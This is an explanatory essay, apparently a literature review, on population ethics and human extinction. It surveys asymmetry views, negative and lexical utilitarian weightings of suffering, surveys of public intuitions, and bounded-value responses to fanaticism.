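So far, the outcomes have been certain, but nobody who has a child or tries to prevent a pandemic knows how the lives that follow will go. Thomas asks how the asymmetry should handle this uncertainty, starting from the Harm Minimization View, on which we ought to choose the option with the least total harm. On this view, the harm to a person in an outcome is how much better off that person could have been under another option, counting non-existence as zero.

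One way to extend this to gambles is to minimise expected harm, but that has an extreme result. Suppose Eve's lifetime welfare will be 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. Creating her carries a tiny expected harm and not creating her carries none, so under this rule we ought not to create her. Thomas finds this implausible. He prefers the view that we may create additional people, but needn't, if their lives would be good in expectation, and that we ought not to create them if their lives would be bad in expectation.

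Thomas then connects risks to one person with mixtures of good and bad lives. He considers creating three people, two with lives at 10 and one with a life at −1. It shouldn't matter which of them gets the bad life, so letting a fair lottery decide doesn't change whether we ought to create them. Each person then has a one in three chance of a life at −1. If only each person's own prospects matter, it also makes no difference if the lottery instead gives all three the same outcome. Thomas assumes that the verdict for three identical people is the same as the verdict for one. So if we ought not to create the original three, we ought not to create a single person who has a one in three chance of a life at −1 and will otherwise live at 10.

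The same reasoning applies to Holtug's argument. If one miserable life in a million makes it wrong to continue the species, a one in a million risk of misery makes it wrong to have a child. People who think it is permissible to have the child therefore have reason to think it is permissible to continue the species. They could instead reject one of Thomas's assumptions. Variable-value theories, for example, hold that the number of identical people can matter, which Thomas assumes it does not.

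Suppose s measures only the ratio of total suffering to total happiness, and we ignore effects on people now alive. Under uncertainty, survival then has a positive expected total when s is below (1 − q)/q, the break-even ratio from the illustrative case. In that case, we should choose survival on the total view, but we may choose either survival or extinction on Thomas's version of the asymmetry. When s is above the ratio, we ought not to bring the future about on either view.

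Thomas can't rank options by a single expected value, however, because pairwise comparisons can form a circle. Suppose there are three options. In the first, Adam lives alone at welfare level 100. In the second, he and two others all live at 105. In the third, he lives at 95 and the two others at 125. The second seems right to choose over the first, since it benefits Adam and the others have good lives. The third seems right to choose over the second, since the same people exist and are better off on average. But it is at least permissible to choose the first over the third, because Adam is worse off in the third and nobody is obliged to create the others. Thomas therefore resolves such circles with a method from voting theory that takes account of how strong the reason is in each pairwise comparison.

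Thomas develops four theories, which differ on two questions. "Soft" theories, unlike "hard" ones, let the happiness of new people justify some cost to people who exist anyway. "Wide" theories, unlike "narrow" ones, require us to create a happier person rather than a different, less happy one. The second question bears on an argument for the value of future lives. Da Silva reports Jeff McMahan's suggestion that if we have a reason to create a better-off person rather than a worse-off one, we also have a reason to create the better-off person rather than nobody. On Thomas's wide theories, we have a reason to prefer the better-off person, but we are never required to create anyone.

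To see what the theories imply for extinction, Thomas supposes that the status quo will probably lead to a great future of 10²⁰ lives, but carries two equally small risks. One is extinction, and the other is a drab future in which just as many people live but their lives are on average barely worth living. We could remove either risk and get the great future instead, but doing so would make people now alive worse off by the same amount in each case. The drab future contains enough bad lives that their total expected badness outweighs this loss.

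| Theory | Accept both risks | Remove the risk of extinction | Remove the risk of the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Narrow, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Wide, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |

On the total view, removing either risk would be permissible, because Thomas gives the two options the same expected total. Like the total view, all four theories imply that we ought not to accept both risks. But none requires us to remove the risk of extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be hard to change the example so that any did. One variant of the narrow, hard theory requires us to accept both risks. In this variant, the good lives in the drab future cancel the bad ones before we compare that future with the great one, so no misery is left to justify the cost. Thomas tentatively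 rejects this variant.

The drab future is still slightly good on average. The terrible future in the illustrative case gives a much stronger reason to make the sacrifice, even on the variant that Thomas rejects, because it has too few good lives to cancel the bad ones. Thomas ends his talk with a similar practical conclusion, that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

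### Harm to people who exist

Other objections to extinction don't depend on the value of adding happy people. Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons it might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She assesses these reasons using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. She rules out the first because people who never exist can't reject a principle, and she also rules out the second. The last two wouldn't apply if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge an assumption they attribute to both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely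 possible people cannot be harmed by never existing.

Contractualists can condemn astronomical suffering more readily than extinction, because its victims would exist and could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to create them for a life of misery. But contractualists usually compare individual complaints without adding them up, so a trillion victims would have no stronger case than one person who suffers as much as each of them does.

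Extinction can also harm people without causing them pain. In an extract from *On Natural Capital* (2026) published by Literary Hub, the economist Partha Dasgupta builds on Jonathan Schell's idea that our own lives would lose value if nobody came after us. Schell's example was the artist, whose work can last only if there are later generations. Dasgupta extends the point to parents, who hope that their values and family customs will outlive them. Handfield's *A good exit* describes similar views. James Lenman compares the prospect of extinction to learning that one can't have children, and Samuel Scheffler argues that many ordinary activities matter to us only because we expect others to go on valuing similar things.

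Humanity will die out at some point, so some generation must suffer this loss. Lenman therefore saw no obvious impersonal reason to care which generation it is. Handfield answers that delaying extinction would help the generation that would otherwise be last, without harming the one that takes its place, which would never have existed without the delay. Concern for the people affected therefore always favours delaying extinction a little longer.

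Handfield acknowledges that this kind of concern is also insensitive to suffering in later generations, for the same reason. He takes no position on whether people are harmed if their lives are so bad that they would prefer never to have existed. If they are not harmed, astronomical suffering is no objection to survival on this view, and the living might even have reason to prolong humanity into such a future for the sake of their own projects.

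### Conserving what is valuable

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Frick applies a similar idea to humanity. He holds that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the right response is to want it to continue. This explains why many people hope that humanity will last a long time but do not want the largest possible population at any one time.

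Whether humanity counts as continuing depends on what we value. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we take "humanity" to mean. Mogensen suggests that people who want to conserve humanity as it is would naturally care whether future people are mentally and physically similar to people now alive. On that view, humanity might not survive through radically different descendants, however good their lives.

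Mogensen's main objection is that neutrality may absorb the value of humanity's survival as it absorbs other goods. Frick's argument was meant for people who think that adding happy lives is neutral, and this objection, if correct, would undermine it for them. But Mogensen says only that neutrality could conceivably absorb this value, and the cases in which it absorbs other goods don't settle whether it does. Those cases compare two worlds that contain the same people, one with the good and one without it. If future people can't exist unless humanity survives, there may be no world that contains the same people but lacks humanity's survival.

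He also doubts that humanity deserves to be conserved. Robert Nozick wrote that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Humans also destroy other valuable things. Over the past 500 years, extinction rates for mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as in the five great mass extinctions, and at those rates, losses could reach a similar scale within three centuries. People who want to conserve what exists have particular reason to regret this. New species may appear later, but that is little comfort to them.

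Conservation gives only a weak reason against astronomical suffering. A permanent regime that kept vast numbers in misery might still preserve humanity. The suffering would count against it only through some other moral concern, or because a humanity that caused it was no longer worth conserving. Mogensen uses the second possibility to argue that conservation cannot justify survival in a future where suffering outweighs happiness. Cohen wanted to protect only things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some value. Mogensen argues that if humanity's survival would bring so much suffering that the total view favours extinction, this is strong evidence that humanity does not meet Cohen's condition.

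## How much more suffering may count than happiness

Whether the suffering in a future outweighs its happiness depends partly on how much a unit of each counts. The total view gives them equal weight. Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, but they differ in how much.

Let H be the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering. Under strict negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts:

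V = −S.

Happiness then matters only if it affects how much suffering there is, or, in a slightly milder version, as a tie-breaker between outcomes with equal suffering. Weak negative utilitarianism counts happiness as well, but multiplies suffering by a fixed weight w, which is greater than 1:

V = H − wS.

Other views give absolute priority to suffering of a certain depth. Philosophers call such rankings lexical, because they work like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. One lexical view applies to experiences. If E is the amount of extreme suffering and M the amount of milder suffering, the value of an outcome is a pair of numbers:

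V = (−E, H − M).

The outcome with less extreme suffering is better, and the second number matters only if E is equal. Another lexical view applies to whole lives. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, uses the name "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism" for the claim that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes an outcome worse, however many good lives come with it. A simple value function that fits this claim is

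V = (−T, W),

where T is the number of such tortured lives and W is the total welfare of everyone else. An hour of agony in a long and happy life adds to E but not to T.

### Survival with a 1% risk

Suppose the good future in the illustrative case contains one unit of happiness and no suffering. The terrible future consists entirely of tortured lives, which together contain one unit of suffering, all of it extreme, and make up one unit of T. With q at 1%, the views value survival as follows.

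| View | Value function | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | H − S | 0.98 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, w = 10 | H − 10S | 0.89 |
| Weak negative utilitarianism, w = 100 | H − 100S | −0.01 |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | −S | −0.01 |
| Priority for extreme suffering | (−E, H − M) | (−0.01, 0.99) |
| Priority for tortured lives | (−T, W) | (−0.01, 0.99) |

Here s equals w, so on the weak view survival stops being better than extinction when w reaches 99. The strict view gives the same figure as a weight of 100, but only by coincidence. If q fell to 0.1%, survival would be worth about 0.9 at a weight of 100 but would still be negative on the strict view. Survival would also be worse than extinction on both lexical views, because the 0.99 in second place can't make up for any shortfall in first place. On the strict view and both lexical views, survival could be better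 than extinction only if it also reduced suffering elsewhere, for example among wild animals.

A realistic good future would also contain some suffering. If that suffering equaled 1% of the happiness, the break-even weight on the weak view would fall from 99 to about 50. On the view that gives priority to extreme suffering, the good future would be worse than extinction if even one person in it suffered extremely.

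### Reasons for giving suffering more weight

The idea is most closely associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all. He later rejected a literal reading of these remarks. Mogensen thinks few philosophers now take strict negative utilitarianism seriously, but he finds Popper's central thought compelling: suffering calls for a moral response in a way that the mere absence of pleasure does not.

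In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that the priority of suffering over happiness grows with intensity. He thinks it may be bad to impose a very unpleasant experience for the sake of a very pleasant one, but far worse to impose extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure. If so, w would have to rise with the intensity of the suffering. Vinding also observes that we prefer not to think about the worst suffering because it is so horrible, which may lead us to underrate it.

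A more radical argument is that there is no happiness to weigh against suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, reports that he has never detected an experience of his own above neutral. After major accomplishments he has mainly felt relief, and if he called a spa visit pleasant, he would mean only that it involved less discomfort than usual. If the same is true of everyone, H is always zero, and even the total view becomes strict negative utilitarianism. But many people say they do have positive experiences. Knutsson does not insist that they are mistaken, and thinks the disagreement may only be about how to label experiences, so his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who labels them differently.

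Thought experiments about a single victim seem to support the lexical views. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld takes our reaction to a similar case as evidence that no amount of happiness can compensate for such misery. Mogensen thinks we are reacting to the wrong of using the child as a means. In his version, the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy the city. He no longer finds it obvious that the city should be sacrificed, though Mayerfeld says a change of this kind doesn't alter his own intuition.

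The weak view has its own difficulty, which is how to define equal amounts of happiness and suffering. Suppose Dana is barely willing to accept an hour of a certain pain in exchange for two hours of a certain pleasure. If we measure amounts by such choices, the pain and the pleasure are equal. Giving suffering a weight of 10 then implies that the exchange makes the world much worse, even though it affects only Dana and she doesn't mind it. A defender of the view could apply the extra weight only when one person suffers and another benefits, or argue that people who have never experienced extreme pain are poor judges of what would make up for it.

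### From milder claims to a threshold

Mogensen shows that a lexical threshold follows from claims that sound much less extreme. He does not endorse the conclusion, but wants to find out what we have to accept if we reject it. He starts from two claims:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However good a group of additional lives may be, adding them makes the outcome worse if enough slightly bad lives come with them.

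He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people who are equally well off in both populations do not affect it.

If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, as the claim about torture holds, then even one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times k slightly bad ones, which contradicts the claim.

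The claim about good lives implies that some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps 10²⁰, would outweigh a trillion blissful lives. A single tortured life is worse than those 10²⁰ lives combined, so it would also outweigh the trillion blissful lives. The same reasoning applies to any number of blissful lives, however good they are.

If at least one future life will certainly be that bad, it would be better if nobody were ever born again. Mogensen mentions two ways to soften this result. We could set the threshold so low that perhaps no one will ever live a life below it. And a ranking of outcomes does not determine what we ought to do, so there may be other reasons to keep humanity going.

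Giving up the assumption that all populations can be ranked makes little difference. The argument then shows only that no amount of happiness can compensate for ten billion tortured lives, rather than for just one. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, so the number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if fewer than one in a billion billion of those people lived such a life.

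We could instead reject the claim about torture and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion people in agony, as the total view implies. This is the reverse repugnant conclusion, and many people find it very hard to believe. A middle position is that we can't rank a large enough population of slightly bad lives against the tortured one. Mogensen shows that, given his other assumptions, the painless end of all sentient life would still not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives that future also contained.

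### When the best lives win

Rejecting the claim about good lives leads to a mirror image of the threshold view, on which some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism, the version of the total view with welfare pairs (a, b), has this result because trivial misery lowers only b and so can't cancel a positive a.

This matters for judging the present world, because most sentient beings are small animals with short lives. Mogensen cites estimates of ten thousand trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens. A cod may produce a million young, almost all of which die before reproducing. If such lives are slightly bad and enough of them can outweigh any good lives, suffering could easily predominate. On the mirror view, the best human lives could still make the world good overall.

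It is unclear how many animals have lives that are only slightly bad. Knutsson reports ratings of farm animal welfare by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and Shields gave them a −8. They nearly agreed on caged laying hens, rating them −8 and −7. It is hard to call a life rated −8 only slightly bad. If the misery in such a life is deep enough to count in a, the mirror view no longer guarantees that good human lives outweigh it.

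The result in the illustrative case depends on the same distinction. Let the good future have an a of 1, and let q = 1%. If the terrible future contains only slight misery, its a is 0, and survival is better than extinction even with 10⁵² victims. If the terrible future contains deep misery with an a of −100, survival has an a of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and extinction is better.

### The sharp break

Lexical views need a break somewhere between mild and extreme suffering. A scale of 100 pains could run from a slight ache to torture, with each pain barely worse than the one before. If, for any two neighbouring pains, a thousand people having the milder one is at least as bad as one person having the worse one, then after 99 steps, 1,000⁹⁹ people having a slight ache is at least as bad as one person being tortured. Anyone who denies this conclusion while adding up people in the ordinary way must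 hold that there are two neighbouring pains, almost impossible to tell apart, such that one person having the worse pain is worse than any number of people having the milder one.

One reply is that, for some range of pains, neither side of the comparison is worse. Mogensen describes a similar proposal by Jacob Nebel for lexical total utilitarianism. On Nebel's proposal, an advantage in a outweighs any loss in b, however large, only if the advantage exceeds some fixed amount. A smaller advantage outweighs a loss in b only if it is large enough relative to that loss, and otherwise we can't rank the two outcomes. This makes the break less sharp but doesn't remove it, because an advantage just above the fixed amount still outweighs any loss.

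People who reject the threshold view because they find the break absurd also have to reject the claim that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, since that claim requires such a break too. Mogensen therefore sets aside general objections to lexical views when he assesses his conclusion, because they also apply to one of his premises.

Toby Ord criticised several of these views, including the weak view and the threshold view, in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He also said they had little support among philosophers. Knutsson (2016) replied in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm not a negative utilitarian"* that several philosophers have defended negative utilitarianism or something close to it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* repeats some of Knutsson's examples. Gustaf Arrhenius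 and Krister Bykvist described themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family", and J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian".

### Smart's objection

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would justify killing everyone. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised a version of it in 1955 against his own theory. In 1958 R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Ord wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support the destruction of the world "even by violent means".

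Mogensen observes that Smart's argument is not strictly valid, because human extinction would leave other sentient beings behind. Knutsson adds that extinction would make room for more wild animals and leave nobody who might one day reduce their suffering. But this reply doesn't help if the weapon would destroy all sentient life for good.

Knutsson's main reply is that traditional (classical) utilitarianism faces a similar problem. Suppose a paradise contains no suffering and its future welfare totals 1,000. If someone could painlessly kill everyone in it and replace them with beings whose welfare would total 1,001, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. A negative utilitarian would have no reason to approve, since there is no suffering to prevent, and would have to object if the new beings would suffer at all.

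Traditional utilitarians can answer that such an opportunity is very unlikely to arise, or that people who never consider mass killing produce better results in the long run. Negative utilitarians can say the same, and Knutsson adds that they have tactical reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values. He also finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. For example, we accept that a vet may put down an injured animal to spare it pain. He concludes that people who prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism need some other reason.

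This reply answers the objection about killing, but not the more general objection that negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight. Knutsson himself separates the two, and Smart's case raises both. Suppose a natural event painlessly ended all sentient life just before a long and almost perfect future, with no wrongdoing and no replacements. Traditional utilitarians would count this as an enormous loss, while strict negative utilitarians would count it as a gain if the future would have contained even one headache.

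Other writers change the theory. The philosophy website Socrethics describes versions that treat human rights as a limit on what anyone may do to reduce suffering. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) replaces the aim of minimising suffering with that of reducing the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy diminished. If helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, as killing them against their will surely would, Häyry's theory doesn't settle what to do without a fuller ethical analysis.

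### Imposing risks for other people's benefit

Suffering can also have special importance in decisions about risk, even if it gets no extra weight when outcomes are ranked. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares two drivers. One speeds slightly, putting pedestrians at a little more risk, to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain. The other does the same only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks the first driver acts rightly and the second does not, because the second imposes a risk of severe harm for a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad.

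He argues that efforts to fill space with happy beings resemble the second driver's behaviour because the possible harm is extreme, the victims have not consented, and the benefit would go to others. He adds that a good future and a terrible one would probably contain different people, so the victims of the terrible future would never have had a chance of the happy lives. If Knutsson is right, this challenges Thomas's argument in the previous section, which treats a mixture of good and bad lives like a lottery in which each person might get either.

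In the illustrative case, survival is worth 0.98 if s is 1, but Knutsson denies that larger benefits to others are enough to justify imposing such a risk. He concludes that we should generally take measures against extinction only if they also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of large-scale severe suffering.

Preventing extinction also saves people now alive, however, so it is not only a pure benefit. Knutsson counts their deaths as he would any other mass death, so he considers ten billion deaths worse than ten million, but he doesn't think extinction makes the loss any worse. He also points out that if we prolong humanity partly for our own sake, we expose future people to risk for our own benefit. The argument is weaker where it is unclear that anyone imposes a risk. For example, stopping an asteroid allows a risky future, but that seems different from setting out to settle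 other planets.

### What surveys find

Psychologists have begun to ask people how they weigh happiness against suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In three of them, participants thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. In two others, participants judged it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones.

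Earlier evidence was sparse. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which 14 people imagined a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it, and none would have changed their mind for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. In another version, ten people would each get a minute of pleasure, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough. These answers look lexical, but the sample was tiny, and people may refuse to cause pain themselves without thinking that the resulting world would be worse.

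Caviola and colleagues also found a large ratio. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, they asked participants what share of people in a new world would have to be happy for them to be willing to press a button that created it. On average, participants wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, this corresponds to a w of 100. With q at 1%, someone who used that ratio would narrowly prefer extinction.

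The public's weight is not settled at 100. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein presents two evaluations commissioned by the Unjournal. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the claim that people think adding a happy person is as good as adding an equally unhappy person is bad, which would put w at 1. He expected answers to depend heavily on context, such as which other populations one could choose. Reinstein called the research a strong start that needs follow-up studies.

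The weight given to suffering can reverse conclusions about whether happiness outweighs it in the world today. A paper on the Socrethics website uses global data on how people rate their lives, and finds that suffering predominates once it gets the extra weight people give it. This result also depends on where the rating scale switches from suffering to happiness.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people about extinction directly, using comparisons like Parfit's between his two nuclear wars. The three samples were drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought we need to prevent human extinction, but they didn't find it uniquely bad compared with catastrophes that almost wipe out humanity but allow it to recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal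 species.

In newer surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more simply whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
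| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

An earlier study found that 78% of Americans thought extinction would be bad. Most participants in the newer research assumed that extinction would involve a great deal of suffering, so their answers partly reflect how they imagined people would die. But on average they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering, and the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. Neither response fits strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering.

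## Whether the loss from extinction has an upper limit

On the total view, the loss from extinction grows without limit as the number of happy lives it prevents increases, even if suffering is given a fixed extra weight. But many people feel that beyond some point, more of the same good things add very little. If they are right, there is a limit to how bad losing a good future can be.

A value function is bounded above if it has a ceiling that no possible future can exceed, and bounded below if it has a floor that no possible future can fall below. Discounting later welfare can also keep a total finite, but it does not put a ceiling on value itself.

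### Value that grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call a view linear if the value a civilization can achieve grows in proportion to the resources it controls. On a linear view, each region of space and time adds to the total independently of the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, in which things go exceptionally well for humanity. They estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one twenty-billionth of the best feasible future.

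Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of a given amount of matter and energy probably produce far more value than almost all other uses. If so, a civilization of free and happy people could span the reachable universe and still fall far short of 1. On a linear view, the maximum loss from extinction is immense, but the expected loss may be a small fraction of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill contrast the best feasible future with "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives in our solar system, with very little suffering among animals or machines. Suppose we must choose between guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. They count a future as near-best if its value is at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*,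 the series that includes the essay, puts the number of stars we could affect at 10²². If common-sense utopia makes ideal use of one star's resources, it is worth 10⁻²² on a linear view, and the gamble is nearly 10¹⁷ times as good.

Someone who took the gamble would almost certainly bring about extinction. Philosophers often call it fanatical to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a sure good. A linear view doesn't by itself require taking the gamble, since we could combine it with a rule against fanatical choices. MacAskill notes this, but he still finds it intuitively wrong to put such a high value on a small chance of a grand future.

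A ceiling reverses the ranking. Suppose x units of good are worth

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/2),

which rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. If common-sense utopia contains 2 units, it is worth 0.63, and the gamble is worth at most 0.00001. No future, however large, can be more than about 1.6 times as good as common-sense utopia. Extinction would then destroy most of what it could ever destroy even if humanity would otherwise have stayed in the solar system.

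A ceiling also limits the force of Bostrom's argument from 10⁵² possible lives. Suppose no future can be worth more than 10¹⁷ good lives counted at full value. Cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, the reduction in his calculation, would then be worth at most a thousandth of one life, rather than 10³⁰ lives.

### The devil's deals

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that avoiding fanaticism has counterintuitive consequences. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

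Each swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. One way out is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, but Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do this. If we keep transitivity, our theory must be either timid or reckless. On a timid theory, in some cases no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. On a reckless theory, any sure payoff, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger finite payoff.

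For anyone who values gambles by their expected value, the choice depends on whether value has an upper limit. If it has none, for any sure payoff and any number n, some other payoff is more than n times as good, so a one in n chance of that payoff is better than the sure one. If there is a limit, some payoffs are so close to it that nothing could be much better. Suppose x years of happy life have a value of 1 − e^(−x/100). The dying person should then accept three swaps and stop at 1,000 years with probability 0.997. Those years have a value of 0.99995, so even 10⁸⁰ years would not justify another 0.1% of risk.

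Diminishing returns alone do not prevent recklessness. If x years were worth log(1 + x), each year would add less than the one before, but the total would still grow without limit. A 1 in 10²¹ chance of living slightly more than 2 to the power of 10²¹ years would then be better than one year for certain.

### The costs of being timid

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, a 9.9% chance of saving even a vast number of lives might be no better. But small steps lead from the first raffle to the second. Suppose a winning ticket now saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. That seems clearly better. In the next version, a winning ticket saves 100,000 or 998 lives with the same odds, which seems better still. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise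 saves nobody. If every step is an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the original.

A ceiling can also make people extremely cautious when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose 10¹⁰ more years of happy life would take someone almost to the ceiling, and she must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. With a low enough ceiling, she should prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra years.

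Bounded views also support some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show an equally happy past, though its historians can't rule out that an earlier generation faked them to hide horrors. If the records are true, the world's value is already near its upper limit, so modest benefits for everyone alive add almost nothing. A policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the records are false, may therefore be better than one that modestly benefits everyone.

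### The costs of being reckless

Reckless theories conflict with principles that are also hard to give up. In the St Petersburg gamble, there is a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who ranks options by expected value should prefer the gamble to any of its prizes. Whatever she won, she would want to swap it for a new gamble of the same kind, even though it would be no better than the one she just played. Beckstead and Thomas show how to construct similar gambles for reckless theories that do not use expected values.

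Under weak further assumptions, recklessness also leads to preferring any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants reach the limits of technology and become almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to create a finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably devote nearly everything to the search, and would continue for as long as they had any doubt that infinite value was impossible.

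These problems give some support to a ceiling from within orthodox decision theory. Mogensen points out that when gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes, natural extensions of the usual axioms require utility to be bounded. Total welfare seems to have no upper limit, so a rational person's utility could not be proportional to it. But utility in this sense reflects her preferences over gambles, so the ceiling could apply to how she weighs risks even if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be.

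We could also leave value unbounded and largely ignore very unlikely extremes. In one version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, we ignore the best and worst possibilities whose chances fall below a threshold, except to break ties. If the threshold is 0.001%, a 0.0011% chance of a large enough future is still better than common-sense utopia. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

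Beckstead and Thomas find every option unpalatable. They allow that our intuitions about recklessness may be unreliable, because nobody can really imagine such large payoffs. They also argue that if we average expected utility across moral theories, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes our own preferences reckless. The 0.001% gamble is a reason to favor a ceiling, but not a decisive one, because a ceiling can have strange consequences.

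### A ceiling on the universe or on humanity's part

A ceiling could apply to the value of the whole universe, including everything beyond our influence. Mogensen considers an S-shaped utility function,

U = L/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + C,

where x is the moral value of the whole world, k sets how sharply the curve bends, and x₀ is its midpoint. L and C determine the ceiling and the floor. He suggests placing the midpoint at the value of a world that contains nothing good or bad. Above the midpoint, each further gain counts for less, so a person with this utility function avoids risk. Below it, each further loss counts for less, so she seeks risk. Her view of human survival can therefore depend on how well things are going in other galaxies.

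Suppose k is 1, a good human future adds 1 to the world's value, and a terrible one subtracts 10. If the rest of the universe is far better than nothing, the terrible future lowers her utility about 35,000 times as much as the good one raises it, so she should prefer extinction even if the chance of a terrible future is only 0.01%. If the rest of the universe is far worse than nothing, the ratio is only about 0.6, so she should prefer survival even if that chance is 60%. But if k is one millionth, the ratio is very close to 10 in both cases, because the curve hardly bends over the range that humanity can affect.

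Moorhouse and MacAskill expect something like the last case. They think the universe very likely contains vast numbers of other civilizations. If so, humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough interval. The value of humanity's future is therefore almost linear even if the value of the universe has an upper limit, and the 0.001% gamble still looks better than common-sense utopia.

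This argument assumes that the curve bends slowly compared with what humanity could add. If common-sense utopia contains 2 units, f bends too quickly for that assumption to hold. A background of B units multiplies the value of every good human future by the same factor, e^(−B/2), so the largest future is still only about 1.6 times as good as common-sense utopia. But with a ceiling that low, other civilizations could already have brought the universe so close to it that nothing humans did would make a noticeable difference.

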